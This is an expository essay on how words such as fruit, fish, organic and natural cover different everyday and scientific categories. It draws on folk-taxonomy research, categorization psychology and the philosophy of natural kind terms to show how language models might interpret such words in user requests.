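# Scientific and everyday categories in the instructions people give to language models

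## How fruit, fish, natural and organic each name more than one category

Many ordinary words cover one set of things in daily talk and another in a science, trade or law. Cooks and shoppers use *fruit* for sweet or sharp-tasting produce, while botanists use it for a particular part of a flowering plant. The set that ordinary speakers group under a word for daily purposes is its everyday category, or folk category. The set that a science, law, trade or profession groups under the same word by an explicit criterion is a technical category. People in conversation usually settle which one they mean without noticing. Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text that now serve as assistants and take requests in plain words. Choosing a category is harder for them because their training text contains both the cook's usage and the botanist's, and a reply has to follow one of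 them.

Suppose a parent types "give me ten fruits for a lunch box" and a language model replies with avocado, cucumber, eggplant, okra, olive, pepper, pumpkin, snow pea, tomatillo and zucchini. The reply is botanically correct, and the Manitoba Museum in Canada lists all ten as botanical fruits that people think of as vegetables. Cucumber sticks and snow peas would be fine in a lunch box, but a child probably wouldn't eat raw eggplant or pumpkin. The parent wanted something like grapes and apple slices, and has to ask again. The same list would suit a biology teacher who wanted fruits that pupils fail to recognize as fruits.

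### Fruit

Botanists classify a structure as a fruit by where it comes from. *What Is A Fruit?* (Kelly, 2014), written for the New York Botanical Garden, defines a fruit as the mature ovary of a flower together with its contents. The ovary encloses the ovules, which become seeds after fertilization. It ripens as the seeds form and later helps to spread them. Sweetness and edibility are irrelevant to this definition, so green beans, okra, wheat grains, black peppercorns and acorns are all fruits.

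Cooks decide whether a food is a fruit by its taste and its place in a meal. Smith (2004), in the *Oxford Encyclopedia of Food and Drink in America*, describes the everyday sense of "fruit" as covering fleshy, typically sweet or sour plant parts that people are likely to eat raw, for dessert or in sweet preserves. As "typically" and "likely" show, this describes tendencies rather than setting a test as the botanist does, so some foods fit it better than others.

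| Item | Part of the plant | In the kitchen | In botany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Ripened ovary with seeds | Usually a vegetable | Fruit |
| Cucumber | Ripened ovary with seeds | Vegetable | Fruit |
| Rhubarb | Leaf stalk | Often a fruit, because cooks put it in pies | Not a fruit |
| Strawberry | Swollen base of the flower, with many tiny dry fruits on its surface | Fruit | Accessory fruit, though some writers withhold the name |

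The everyday category of fruit leaves out savory botanical fruits, but it also includes rhubarb, which is not a botanical fruit. An assistant therefore can't turn a list of botanical fruits into a list of everyday ones just by deleting the savory items.

Three sources that apply the technical criterion agree about the strawberry's anatomy but disagree about whether to call it a fruit. Its red flesh is the receptacle, the base on which the parts of the flower sit. The specks on the surface are achenes, each a dry fruit with one seed inside, and a plant-science review, *Molecular mechanisms of plant hormones and sugars regulates strawberry fruit development* (2026), calls these "the true fruits". Kelly classifies the whole strawberry as an accessory fruit, meaning one whose flesh grows from tissue other than the ovary. Wolfe (2020), in *Fruit or Vegetable?*, a gardening article from Washington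 State University, says that strawberries are "not a fruit at all". A 1934 dictionary definition that Smith quotes would include the strawberry, because it counts adjacent tissue that is inseparable from the ovary as part of the fruit. Wolfe's stricter rule also puts the apple in doubt, because most of an apple's flesh grows from tissue around the ovary too.

The question of whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable mixes scientific and everyday categories. Kelly points out that botany has no strict definition of *vegetable*. Wolfe offers one (any root, stem or leaf) but also counts broccoli and cauliflower, which are flower buds, as vegetables. Kelly's position holds up better, and it means a tomato can be a fruit in botany and a vegetable in the kitchen without contradiction.

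Botanical usage has also entered everyday speech, but unevenly. For Live Science's *Surprising Truths About Fruits and Vegetables*, a reporter polled 35 people in Manhattan. Eighteen called the tomato a fruit, but 30 called squash a vegetable, and all but one said the same of string beans. A street poll of that size proves little, but it fits a botanist's remark in the same article that everyone seems to have learned the botanical fact about the tomato and about nothing else. The tomato may therefore be a poor guide to how a given speaker uses the word "fruit".

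A local definition is a meaning that one document, firm or community gives to a word for its own use. For example, the European Union's *Council Directive 2001/113/EC* (2001), on jams and marmalades, counts carrots, sweet potatoes and rhubarb stalks as fruit, so its category of fruit matches neither the cook's nor the botanist's.

### Fish

An assistant that recognizes a technical question about fruit can use a single botanical criterion, which is disputed only in borderline cases. Biology has no such criterion for *fish* because of how biologists now classify living things.

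They group them by descent. The unit is the clade, which Thanukos (2009), in *A Name by Any Other Tree*, defines as an ancestor and all the organisms descended from it, living or extinct. Thanukos gives a simple test. Imagine the tree of life as a real tree and clip off one branch. Everything on that branch makes up a clade. If a group needs a second cut, to remove some of the twigs that came away with the first, it is not one. The part of the tree that matters for fish looks like this:

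```
Jawed vertebrates
├─ Sharks and rays
└─ Bony vertebrates
   ├─ Ray-finned fishes (salmon, carp, tuna)
   └─ Lobe-finned branch
      ├─ Coelacanths
      └─ Lungfishes + land vertebrates
         ├─ Lungfishes
         └─ Land vertebrates (frogs, birds, whales, humans)
```

Salmon are ray-finned fishes, and lungfishes are lobe-finned. The smallest group that contains both, along with their common ancestor and all its descendants, is the bony vertebrates, which also include frogs, hawks and people. A group that keeps salmon and lungfishes but leaves out the land vertebrates is what biologists call paraphyletic, meaning that it contains an ancestor but only some of its descendants. Adding sharks does not change this, because the land vertebrates also descend from the older ancestor that sharks share with salmon and lungfishes.

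The argument depends on how lungfishes are classified. Nineteenth-century naturalists were unsure, and at first took them for amphibians. In *Giant lungfish genome elucidates the conquest of land by vertebrates*, Meyer, Schloissnig and colleagues (2021) compared 697 genes across ten vertebrates and, separately, stretches of DNA that do not code for proteins. Both analyses identified lungfishes as the closest living relatives of land vertebrates, with a common ancestor about 420 million years ago. A lungfish is therefore more closely related to a cow than to a salmon. The toxicology review *Advancing One Health Toxicology Through the Common Carp (Cyprinus carpio) Model* (2026) makes a similar comparison for an earlier branch of the evolutionary tree: a typical ray-finned fish is more closely related to a human than to a shark.

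Specialists have drawn different conclusions from this for their reference works. In *Phylogenetic classification of bony fishes*, Betancur-R, Wiley and colleagues (2017) based their classification on a family tree of nearly 2,000 species. They complain that two leading sources in the field still mix groups based on descent with groups based on tradition.

Biologists still use working definitions of fish based on bodily traits. The University of Hawaii's *What is a Fish?*, a teaching text, gives two that scientists generally accept. Under the first, a fish is an aquatic vertebrate with gills and fin-shaped limbs. The second adds a body temperature that follows the surroundings and a body usually covered with scales. The two definitions cover nearly the same animals, but tunas fit the second badly because they keep themselves warmer than the water around them. Scientists also disagree about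 the hagfish, a jawless, eel-shaped animal. Such definitions work well in a classroom or an aquarium, but they describe a type of body that does not correspond to one whole branch of the evolutionary tree.

Three test items come out differently under these criteria:

- **Whale.** It has no gills, so both trait definitions exclude it. By descent it is a land vertebrate whose ancestors went back to the sea, which puts it inside the smallest branch that holds both salmon and lungfishes. Everyday usage varies by community: fishermen in the Brazilian state of Ceará, according to *Ethnotaxonomical considerations and usage of ichthyofauna in a fishing community* (2013), group whales, dolphins and manatees with the fish.
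- **Jellyfish.** It has no backbone and belongs with corals and sea anemones. Trait definitions and descent both leave it out, and only the name suggests otherwise.
- **Shellfish.** Crustaceans and mollusks also lie outside both biological groupings, but the fishing trade counts them in. NOAA's *Types of Fish* (2011), from the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, reports that in fisheries the word covers any marine or aquatic animal that people harvest. Animals with a backbone, gills and fins then need a name of their own, *finfish*. Read to the letter, the trade definition would even admit a jellyfish that someone had netted for food.

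Biology can settle some cases of what counts as a fish, but not every case. No biological criterion makes a shrimp a fish. An assistant that answers "scientifically, a whale is not a fish" is relying on a definition based on traits. That is reasonable in a school exercise, but the answer does not follow from the family tree alone.

### Organic

The two main senses of *organic* share a history but very little else. World Wide Words, a site on English usage, traces the word from "having organs", and so "living", to organic chemistry, which began as the study of substances from living things. Chemists once thought these substances required a vital spark and could not be made outside a body. The synthesis of urea from inorganic material in 1828 ended that idea, and *organic chemistry* came to mean the chemistry of carbon compounds in general. Farmers later drew on the word's older association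 with life when they applied it to a system that used only fertilizers and pesticides derived from living things.

In present-day chemistry, organic describes most substances that contain carbon. Science News Explores' *Scientists Say*, written for young readers, includes anything with carbon, but chemists usually leave out carbon dioxide and the carbonates, and they have no agreed exact definition. Crowley (2023), in an article for the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, lists table salt, which contains no carbon, among the inorganic examples. In farming, organic refers to a certified method of production. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), for instance, requires at least 95 percent certified organic content in a product sold as organic.

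Something can meet one criterion and fail the other. The sugar in any apple is organic to a chemist, but the organic label on an apple depends only on what the grower did. Crowley notes that the label usually means the producer avoided certain molecules that are organic in the chemist's sense. Factory-made urea fertilizer, for example, is organic in this sense, but the general rule bars organic farms from using it because it is synthetic.

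Apples and oranges are fruits to both cooks and botanists, so one can picture *fruit* as a single category whose boundary shifts. *Organic* is different because carbon chemistry and certified farming are separate categories, and an assistant has to choose which one is meant. A neighboring word usually settles the choice, as in "organic compound" or "organic carrots." "Is this fertilizer organic?" is harder because either a chemistry student or a certified grower could ask it, and for urea the correct answers are opposite. Boundary questions arise only after the assistant has chosen a sense, and they depend on which sense it chose. For the student, the question might be whether carbon dioxide counts as organic, and for the grower, whether a substance is on the permitted list.

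### Natural

*Natural* is the least informative of the four words for an assistant. Its meaning depends on what the speaker is contrasting it with, which may be the synthetic, the processed, the cultivated or, in other conversations, the supernatural. A supermarket carrot is natural compared with a boiled sweet but fairly unnatural compared with a wild plant, since growers have bred carrots for centuries. Vanillin, the main flavor molecule of vanilla, has the same structure whether it comes from a pod or a factory, so the difference is in its history, and buyers decide how much that matters to them.

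Some sciences give "natural" a narrow technical meaning. Chemists call a compound that a living organism makes a natural product, including nicotine and the poison in hemlock, which are not what people want when they ask for natural remedies. In shops and kitchens, the word expresses approval as well as describing something. Two people can agree on every fact about how a factory makes a sweetener and still disagree about whether the sweetener is natural, and no science has a settled criterion that would show one of them to be wrong.

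Organic farming rules give "natural" a usable meaning by contrasting it with "synthetic". A USDA leaflet explains that organic production generally allows natural substances and prohibits synthetic ones. The word still does not decide every case, and the department keeps a National List of allowed and prohibited substances.

No such list defines "a natural sweetener", so the assistant has to work out what the user is contrasting "natural" with. Honey would fit most of the contrasts a user might have in mind. A purified stevia extract comes from a plant but goes through a lot of processing, so it suits someone avoiding synthetic ingredients but may disappoint someone avoiding processed ones.

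### Sense, boundary and strictness

An assistant that meets the word "fruit", "fish", "natural" or "organic" has to work out which category the user means, which for the lunch box is the cook's. Separately, it has to decide what falls inside that category. Choosing the cook's sense of "fruit" rules out pumpkin but leaves open whether avocado and rhubarb count, and choosing the botanist's sense leaves open whether the strawberry does.

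The remaining question is how strict the user is about the category's boundary. A parent who asked for ten fruits would probably accept cherry tomatoes as the tenth, but a botany examiner would not accept rhubarb. A model can read a request too literally, by keeping to a definition or wording when the context shows that the speaker meant something else, or too loosely, by departing from the stated words further than the speaker wanted.

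The three questions can need separate answers within a single request. Suppose a host asks for a dinner menu with "no fish". The host plainly means "fish" in the kitchen sense, but may need to say whether its boundary includes prawns. How strictly to apply the request depends on the reason for it. A teaspoon of anchovy sauce in the stew may not matter if the guest merely dislikes a plate of cod, but it matters a great deal if the guest is allergic.

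## How people classify plants, animals and food in everyday life

An assistant that uses a word in its everyday sense still has to know what ordinary speakers include in it. Anthropologists gathered the earliest detailed evidence by asking people in small farming and hunting communities to name and group the plants and animals around them. Psychologists later gave similar tasks to American students and to people who work with trees. In most of these studies, everyday and scientific groupings agree well on individual kinds, such as oak or dog, and less well on larger groups. Foods are harder to arrange in a single system than plants and animals are.

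### Berlin's ranks

A folk taxonomy is a community's ranked system of names and groups for plants and animals. The anthropologist Brent Berlin did much of his fieldwork among speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico. He established the usual terms for the ranks, and *Folk biology and the anthropology of science* (Atran, 1998) lists them with English examples.

| Rank | English examples | Tzeltal example |
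|---|---|---|
| Life form | Tree, bird, fish | *te'* (tree) |
| Generic | Oak, robin, shark | *hihte'* (oak) |
| Specific | White oak, mountain robin | *sakyok* (a kind of oak) |

Berlin's full scheme adds the kingdom (plant or animal) above these ranks and the varietal, such as swamp white oak, below them. Most groups in any folk taxonomy are generics, which have short everyday names and often correspond to one scientific species or genus. People identify life forms by a few visible features, such as stem type or skin covering. Some life forms, such as *tree*, have no scientific counterpart. The legume family alone includes trees, vines and bushes.

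*Covert Categories and Folk Taxonomies* (Berlin, Breedlove and Raven, 1968) reports that Tzeltal speakers placed about 80 percent of their plant names under four life forms (trees, vines, grasses and herbs). Cacti, agaves and bamboos belonged to none of them. The five named kinds of Tzeltal oak cover ten botanical species, one of which speakers divide between two names. Folk and scientific classifications of oaks therefore overlap heavily at the level of the genus but differ one level below it.

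Berlin and his co-workers also found categories that had no name. Tzeltal has no single word for "plant", but speakers easily separated plant names from animal names when the researchers gave them both on slips of paper. They also put five gourds and squashes together, although the language had no word for that group. A dictionary would therefore miss some of the categories that speakers use.

People differ in which rank they use most readily. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch expected American students to think of living things at the level of *maple* and *trout*, in line with Berlin's fieldwork. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) recount in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* that the students used *tree* and *fish* instead. On a nature walk that Atran describes, American students had no word more specific than "tree" for 75 percent of the tree species they saw.

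The students still expected narrower groups, such as trout and oak, to have properties of their own. Coley and colleagues asked them and Maya villagers in Guatemala how likely it was that a property of one group, such as an enzyme found in all trout, also belonged to a larger group, such as all fish. Both the students and the villagers were much more confident when the larger group was a generic, such as trout or oak, than when it was a life form, such as fish or tree. So a user who says only "tree" may still expect an assistant's advice to differ between an oak and a maple.

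### The cassowary among the Karam

Zoologists class the cassowary, a large flightless animal of New Guinea and Australia, as a bird, but the Karam (also spelled Kalam) of the New Guinea highlands do not. Ralph Bulmer, an anthropologist who worked with them, examined why in *Why is the cassowary not a bird?* (1967). Krech's *The Nature and Culture of Birds* treats Bulmer's answer as a famous example of how cultures differ in classifying "things that fly".

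The cassowary's body partly explains why the Karam did not class it as a bird, since it cannot fly and its feathers look like coarse hair. Bulmer thought that their relationship with the animal mattered more. In the forest they called cassowaries their siblings and cousins. According to the Brazilian bird blog A Passarinhóloga, he concluded that a deep, mystical tie between people and animal kept it out of the bird category. Atran notes that animals and plants of special cultural interest often fall outside a community's life forms. Maize has a similar position among the Maya.

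Bulmer's account rests on long fieldwork, which can uncover reasons that a researcher would not know to ask about. But it cannot easily show whether the Karam set the cassowary apart because of its odd body or its special place in their thinking, since they had only one such animal and it had both. Another New Guinea people, the Rofaifo, put cassowaries with the mammals, so an unusual body can also lead people to move an animal into a different life form. In either community, a correct answer to a request for "all the birds here" would leave out the cassowary.

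### How Maya villagers and Americans sort mammals

Bulmer's case concerns one animal, whereas *The Tree of Life* (López, Atran, Coley, Medin and Smith, 1997) compares how two populations group many mammals. These were the Itza' Maya, who farm and hunt in the Guatemalan rainforest, and people raised in rural Michigan. According to Atran, twelve people from each population sorted cards naming their own region's mammals into piles of animals that belonged together. They merged the piles into larger ones until they wanted to stop, then returned to the first piles and split them. The researchers measured the distance between two animals by how early in this sequence a person had joined them.

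The researchers next checked whether the people in each population agreed closely enough to justify an average, and found that they did. Averaging produced one tree diagram for the Itza' and one for the Michigan group, which the researchers compared with a scientific classification of the same animals.

The names matched biological species well, with 30 of the 40 basic mammal names in Michigan and 36 of the 42 Itza' names each referring to exactly one species. *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* (Atran, Medin and Ross, 2002) gives average correlations between folk and scientific groupings across a wider set of studies, in which Maya, Native American Menominee and other US participants sorted mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and trees. A correlation of 1 would mean that the distances between species in the two classifications rose and fell in perfect step. The average was 0.75 at the generic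 level and about 0.5 when the higher levels were included. At 0.5, the scientific classification accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the everyday one.

The method probably raised the agreement in two ways. First, the Michigan group had to sort animals by how far they "go together by nature", and the Itza' by whether they were companions of the same "natural lineage". Both instructions suggest biological kinship. Second, the scientific classification was an older type that combines descent with bodily resemblance. Atran found that folk taxonomies generally agree least with classifications based strictly on descent, which have no separate branch for *fish*.

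The places where the sortings departed from biology show what else people were paying attention to:

| Grouping | Who made it | Likely basis | Biological position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats with dogs | Both | Size, ferocity, distance from people | Each is closer to other carnivore families |
| Opossum with skunk and porcupine | Both | Appearance and behavior | The opossum is the only local marsupial |
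| Monkeys with raccoons and squirrels | Itza' | Life in the trees | A primate, a carnivore and a rodent |
| Bats with birds | Itza' | Outward resemblance | Bats are mammals |

Direct usefulness explains little of this, because the Itza' also name and classify many plants they do not use. Ecology explains more, since the same group of tree-dwelling mammals emerged when the researchers asked the Itza' which animals interacted most with important forest plants.

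The Michigan participants had learned at school that bats are mammals, and they placed bats next to rats, although bats are evolutionarily no closer to rats than to cats. Atran concludes that science lessons may mainly correct the label and leave the rest of the everyday system unchanged. The Manhattan poll on tomatoes and string beans fits this pattern.

Medin and Atran point out in *The Native Mind* that the Itza' and the Americans differed in age, schooling, literacy, livelihood and language, so comparing them cannot show which difference produced a given result. The Itza' participants were also elders who spoke a dying language, while most Itza' now speak mainly Spanish. The strongest evidence from this design comes from the results the two groups share, because they have so little else in common.

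### Tree specialists with different jobs

Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran (1997), in *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts*, avoided many of those differences by comparing three groups from one part of the United States who all knew trees well but used that knowledge for different work. They asked taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers to sort the names of local trees.

The taxonomists largely followed the scientific classification. The maintenance workers also sorted by the tree's form but weighted particular features differently. The landscapers grouped trees by their use in a planting. The researchers then asked which trees would share an unfamiliar property, such as susceptibility to a disease. The taxonomists and maintenance workers relied on their own groupings to answer, but the landscapers did not. Landscapers evidently have at least two ways of grouping the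 same trees and switch between them depending on the question.

Practical expertise can even make people's categories less like biological ones. Boster and Johnson (1989) found that commercial fishermen sorted ocean fish less consistently with the scientific classification than novices did, possibly because the fishermen were also thinking about their work. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a user with professional knowledge of fish wants the zoologist's category.

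These card-sorting studies show which groupings people have readily available, but not what they would mean by a word in a request, because the participants didn't need the cards for anything. A landscaper who asks for "small trees for a parking lot" has stated a purpose, whereas someone sorting cards has to supply one or sort without one. Other researchers have varied the stated purpose directly, which better tests how one speaker moves between categories.

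### Typical and untypical fruit

Sorting puts each card in one pile or another, so it doesn't show typicality, which is how good an example of a category people judge a thing to be. In *On the Internal Structure of Perceptual and Semantic Categories* (1973), Rosch had students rate the typicality of fruits on a scale from 1, for the best examples, to 7. Apples averaged 1.3, strawberries 2.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2.

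Rosch and Mervis (1975) later used a list of twenty fruits ordered by typicality, which the textbook publisher Macmillan reprints. Orange, apple and banana come first, in that order, and coconut, tomato and olive come last. Strawberry is ninth, ahead of blueberry. The order has little to do with botany, since tomatoes and olives are undisputed botanical fruits, while botanical writers disagree about whether strawberries are.

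Rosch and Mervis explained these ratings by family resemblance, proposing that people compare an item with the properties that many members of the category share rather than check it against a definition. An apple, unlike an olive, has the sweetness and bright color of many fruits. Medin and Rips, in *Concepts and Categories*, report that typicality rose closely with the number of shared properties an item had. Schuster (2022), in *Prototype frames*, adds that properties differ in weight: sweetness makes a food a more typical fruit than bright color does.

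People sometimes judge the best examples of a category to be members that differ from the average. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate how good an example of a tree each of 48 trees was. Novices favored trees they had heard of, experts favored tall trees without weedy habits, and neither group rated the average trees as the best examples. The Itza' similarly judged the jaguar to be among the "truest" mammals, while Michigan participants treated squirrels and raccoons as more typical than bobcats. A list of typical examples collected from American students may therefore be a poor guide to what other users have in mind.

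Researchers have since reused ratings like Rosch's to test language models. The ratings are useful for predicting which examples come to mind first, but less useful for deciding what satisfies a request, because some requests call for an atypical example. Someone who asks for "a fruit" to put in a lunch box will probably be happy with an apple. Someone who asks for "an unusual fruit to try" wants something less typical, such as a pomegranate, which ranks sixteenth of the twenty but is plainly a fruit in the kitchen.

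### Borderline items

A low rating also does not show whether people count the item as a member of the category. A penguin is an atypical bird, but few English speakers would deny that it is a bird. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, therefore asked students for yes-or-no answers on 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as apple and fruit, and repeated the questions in a second session.

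People agreed with one another about clear cases, such as that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but disagreed about intermediate ones, such as whether bookends are furniture. When asked again, individuals changed their answers about 22 percent of the time on intermediate items, compared with less than 3 percent for the best examples and the clear non-members. Hampton, in *Concepts in human adults*, lists this inconsistency among the main reasons psychologists gave up the idea that most everyday concepts have definitions.

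A student who says an olive is a *fruit* one day and not the next may have a vague everyday category, or may have thought of botany the first day and cooking the second. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it named the category without giving any context. But vagueness must be part of the answer, since people also changed their minds about whether bookends are furniture, a word with no separate scientific meaning.

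If users would reverse their own decisions on borderline items 22 percent of the time, an assistant cannot match them every time, however well it understands the request. Marking it wrong for including an olive would treat one person's answer on one day as the boundary of the category. Hampton also warns that nearly all of this research used university students, so agreement among other adults could be different.

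### One food in several categories

Folk taxonomies usually give each animal one place at each rank, so a dog is not also a cat. Atran points out that foods and other things defined by their use don't work this way. An avocado, for example, may be a fruit or a vegetable depending on how someone serves it.

*Food for Thought* (Ross and Murphy, 1999) reports a series of experiments on how American students classify food. The students named the categories that particular foods belonged to, rated how well foods fitted various categories and sorted foods into groups. They regularly used two systems, one based on the type of food, such as fruit, meat or bread, and the other on the occasion for eating it, such as breakfast foods or snacks. Psychologists call this cross-classification, meaning that one item belongs to categories from different systems, as when an egg is both an animal product and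 a breakfast food.

When the students sorted foods freely, they grouped them mostly by type rather than by the occasion for eating them, and food types came to mind more readily than occasions did. Students also relied more on type to guess whether two foods shared a biochemical property, but they relied more on occasion to guess whether people would eat the foods in the same situation. A free sort alone would have understated the importance of categories based on occasion.

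Requests about food often specify both a type of food and an occasion for eating it. An answer to "Ten fruits for a lunch box" has to satisfy both. A list of botanical fruits that includes raw eggplant fails on both counts. An assistant that uses the everyday sense of *fruit* but ignores the occasion could still give a poor answer, such as lemons. They are fairly typical fruits in Rosch and Mervis's list, but few children eat one at lunch.

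### What people mean by natural

People consider a food's history when deciding whether to call it "natural". In *The Meaning of "Natural"* (2005) and a follow-up the next year, the psychologist Paul Rozin asked Americans to rate how natural foods and other substances were after various changes. Their ratings depended more on the process than on the resulting content. Adding something to water and then removing it lowered the ratings, even though the water ended up as it began. Inserting a single gene into a plant or animal lowered the ratings more than domestication did, although domestication alters many genes.

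As with vanillin from a pod or a factory, no chemical test of the product could reproduce these judgments.

Rozin, Fischler and Shields-Argelès (2012) asked people in five European countries and the United States to define "natural" in their own words. Respondents gave it an almost entirely positive meaning and explained it mostly by what was absent, such as additives, pollution or human interference. Asking for free definitions avoids suggesting the researcher's categories to people, but it also encourages them to describe an ideal. A shopper who defines natural food as untouched by human hands may still call pasteurized milk natural.

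## Whether science or everyday use decides what a word covers

A fisherman in Ceará who counts whales as fish might be mistaken about whales, or his word for fish might cover different animals from the biologist's. Fieldworkers can record which animals he calls fish, but that can't settle which explanation is right. The same question applies to the lunch-box list. If *fruit* means whatever botanists find fruits to be, then an assistant that offers a parent okra and zucchini has used the word correctly, and the parent's idea of fruit is wrong.

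Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether science or everyday use decides what a word covers. Most of their examples are natural kind terms, which are words such as *water* and *gold* for groupings that people think exist in nature independently of human purposes. Psychologists and philosophers have since tested some of the claims from this debate on people with no training in philosophy.

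### Putnam's argument for deferring to science

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made the best-known case for science in 1975. His target was a traditional view that combines two assumptions. One is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain mental state. The other is that a word's meaning fixes its extension, which is the set of things the word is true of. If both assumptions hold, two people in the same mental state must use a word for the same things. Putnam described a case in which they do not:

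1. Somewhere in the galaxy is a planet called Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like Earth. Many of its people even speak English. But the liquid in its lakes is not H2O. It is a different substance with a long formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst.
2. Modern chemists can tell the two liquids apart. Visitors from Earth would eventually report that "water" on Twin Earth means XYZ.
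3. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told them apart. Take an English speaker on Earth at that date and his exact double on Twin Earth, with the same thoughts and feelings.
4. The first man's word applied to H2O and his double's applied to XYZ. Their mental states matched but the extensions of their words did not, so the two assumptions cannot both be true.

Someone could object to the last step by saying that "water" covered both liquids in 1750 and that its meaning narrowed later. Putnam's answer relies on how people teach such words. A person who points to a glass and says "this is water" intends the word to cover anything that is the same liquid as what is in the glass. People may have to investigate what counts as the same liquid, and their early answers can be wrong. On this account, an Earth speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have made a mistake, although no one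 alive then could have corrected it.

Ordinary speakers can use a word like "gold" without knowing any chemistry. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that he had the same idea of both trees. His word "elm" still applied only to elms, because other members of his community could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labor. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can test the metal. The wearers depend on the testers, since most wearers want real gold and not something that only looks like it. Putnam gave "chair" as an example of a word that needs no experts.

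Under the division of linguistic labor, scientists aren't always the authority on what the words in a request cover. A shopper who asks for organic carrots depends on an inspector who knows how the farm grew them, not on a chemist. A parent who asks for fruit can recognize an apple without consulting anyone. Putnam's argument is strongest when the speaker wants an expert's verdict, and that expert may be a tradesperson or a government official.

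Putnam also treated each sense of a word as a separate word, as if *rabbit* the animal and *rabbit* the coward carried different subscripts. He admitted that this was a severe idealization. Because of it, his argument cannot show whether a given speaker who says "fruit" is using the botanist's word or the cook's, though it can explain why the botanist's word covers a plant that no botanist has yet examined.

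Many philosophers accept at least the general claim of externalism, that what a speaker means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025). Philosophers of science have been more doubtful about applying it to natural kinds. *Natural kind terms again* (Raatikainen, 2021) defends the view against two such critics, Häggqvist and Wikforss. They object that it works only if each natural kind has a hidden structure that makes it the kind it is, which many philosophers of science deny.

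### Everyday kinds with purposes of their own

In *Are Whales Fish?*, the philosopher John Dupré argues that everyday and scientific classification are largely independent, and that everyday kinds usually have equally good reasons behind them. He rejects the idea that everyday words are early attempts at scientific ones. Cooks call several species onions because they flavor a stew. Biologists have found no reason to group those species together, but whether a plant flavors a stew is still a fact about the plant.

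Dupré finds that *whale* is not a biological category. Dictionaries exclude dolphins, which are too small to count as whales, even though dolphins are more closely related to toothed whales than toothed whales are to baleen whales.

According to Dupré, the common argument that whales cannot be fish because they are mammals assumes the point in dispute, that no mammal is a fish. The word *mammal* entered everyday speech from science, so biologists decide what it covers. *Fish* is an old everyday word that matches no single biological group. Teachers could tell children that whales are mammalian fish, and the children would still learn that whales suckle their young.

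Dupré once concluded from this that whales are fish, but he changed his mind because almost all educated speakers now refuse to call a whale a fish. He accepts their usage as decisive, though he thinks they changed it for bad reasons. This concession limits his argument. A good practical reason for grouping whales with tuna does not entitle an assistant to ignore how its users speak.

It also brings his view closer to Putnam's than he may intend. If speakers stopped calling whales fish because they thought scientists had settled the question, they were deferring to science, even if biologists had no answer. Science can therefore change an everyday category without making it match a scientific one.

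The philosopher Michael Weisberg has argued that everyday kinds and chemical kinds do not match one to one, even for water, Putnam's main example. A chemist may count heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, as water for one purpose and distinguish it from ordinary water for another. Asking a chemist what counts as water therefore gives no single answer, because it depends on the chemist's purpose.

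### Usefulness and prediction

If usage can change, people can ask which categories they should have. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zack Davis debated this in essays that also used whales and fish as examples.

Alexander's *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014) judges a category by how well it serves the people who use it. He imagines telling King Solomon that whales are not fish. Solomon's Hebrew word covered sea creatures in general, and a king who has to organize fishing fleets has good reason to group whales with fish. Solomon makes no factual error unless he also believes that whales have gills. Alexander compares category boundaries to national borders, which can be convenient or inconvenient but not true or false. The idea predates Alexander. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes to William James the view that a category's essence is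 whichever properties matter most for one's current purposes.

Davis's *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) judges a category by the predictions it supports. A good category groups things that share many properties, so that someone who observes a few of those properties can infer the rest. People who move a boundary for some other reason will make worse predictions, even if they call the choice a matter of convenience.

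Davis's *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* answers a 2021 Twitter thread by Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares had argued that ancestry gives no reason to exclude dolphins from the category of fish.

Davis's test is stricter than Alexander's, but it does not automatically favor science. The cook's category of fruit is good for predicting taste and when people will eat something, but poor for predicting seeds and flowers, and the reverse is true of the botanist's category. Both writers would probably reject a "fruit" category that contained apples, okra and rhubarb but no pears, since it would serve no obvious purpose and predict almost nothing. Neither test identifies the category a speaker has in mind, because a person can use a poor category and still expect a listener to follow it.

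### How well H2O predicts what people call water

Putnam's argument is about what the word *water* applies to, whoever is speaking. Psychologists drew from it a related claim about how people think, called psychological essentialism, which holds that people believe a hidden inner nature makes a thing what it is. The strong form of this claim predicts that people decide whether to call a liquid water based on whether they think it is H2O.

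Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, tested this prediction by asking students how much H2O was in various liquids, some called water and some not. The students put tea at 91 percent H2O and salt water at 83 percent, though only salt water is called water. They thought H2O was the main ingredient in most of the liquids not called water, and their estimates for the two groups overlapped a good deal. Malt also found that students' ratings of how typical a kind of water was depended more on how central it was to human life than on how much H2O they thought it contained.

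The linguist Barbara Abbott replied that tea is water with something added, and that people call it "tea" because that name is more informative. This is plausible for tea, but a customer who ordered water would still send tea back, even though it is mostly H2O. If Abbott is right, the word *water* can cover more than people would accept when they ask for water.

Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, studied Italian chemists and laypeople to repeat and extend Malt's work. On average, the laypeople estimated that the listed waters were 69 percent H2O and the other liquids 51 percent, while the chemists estimated 96 and 68 percent. Both groups rated waters as more typical the more central they were to human life (correlations of 0.87 for laypeople and 0.80 for chemists). Typicality did not reliably correlate with estimated H2O in either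 group, although the estimates slightly improved predictions of the chemists' typicality ratings once the researchers accounted for centrality.

The laypeople's low estimates weaken the case against essentialism a little, because someone who thinks river water is two-thirds H2O may just know little chemistry, and Putnam never required speakers to know it. But the strong claim would fail even with correct estimates, since a cup of tea contains a higher proportion of H2O than seawater does, and we don't call tea water.

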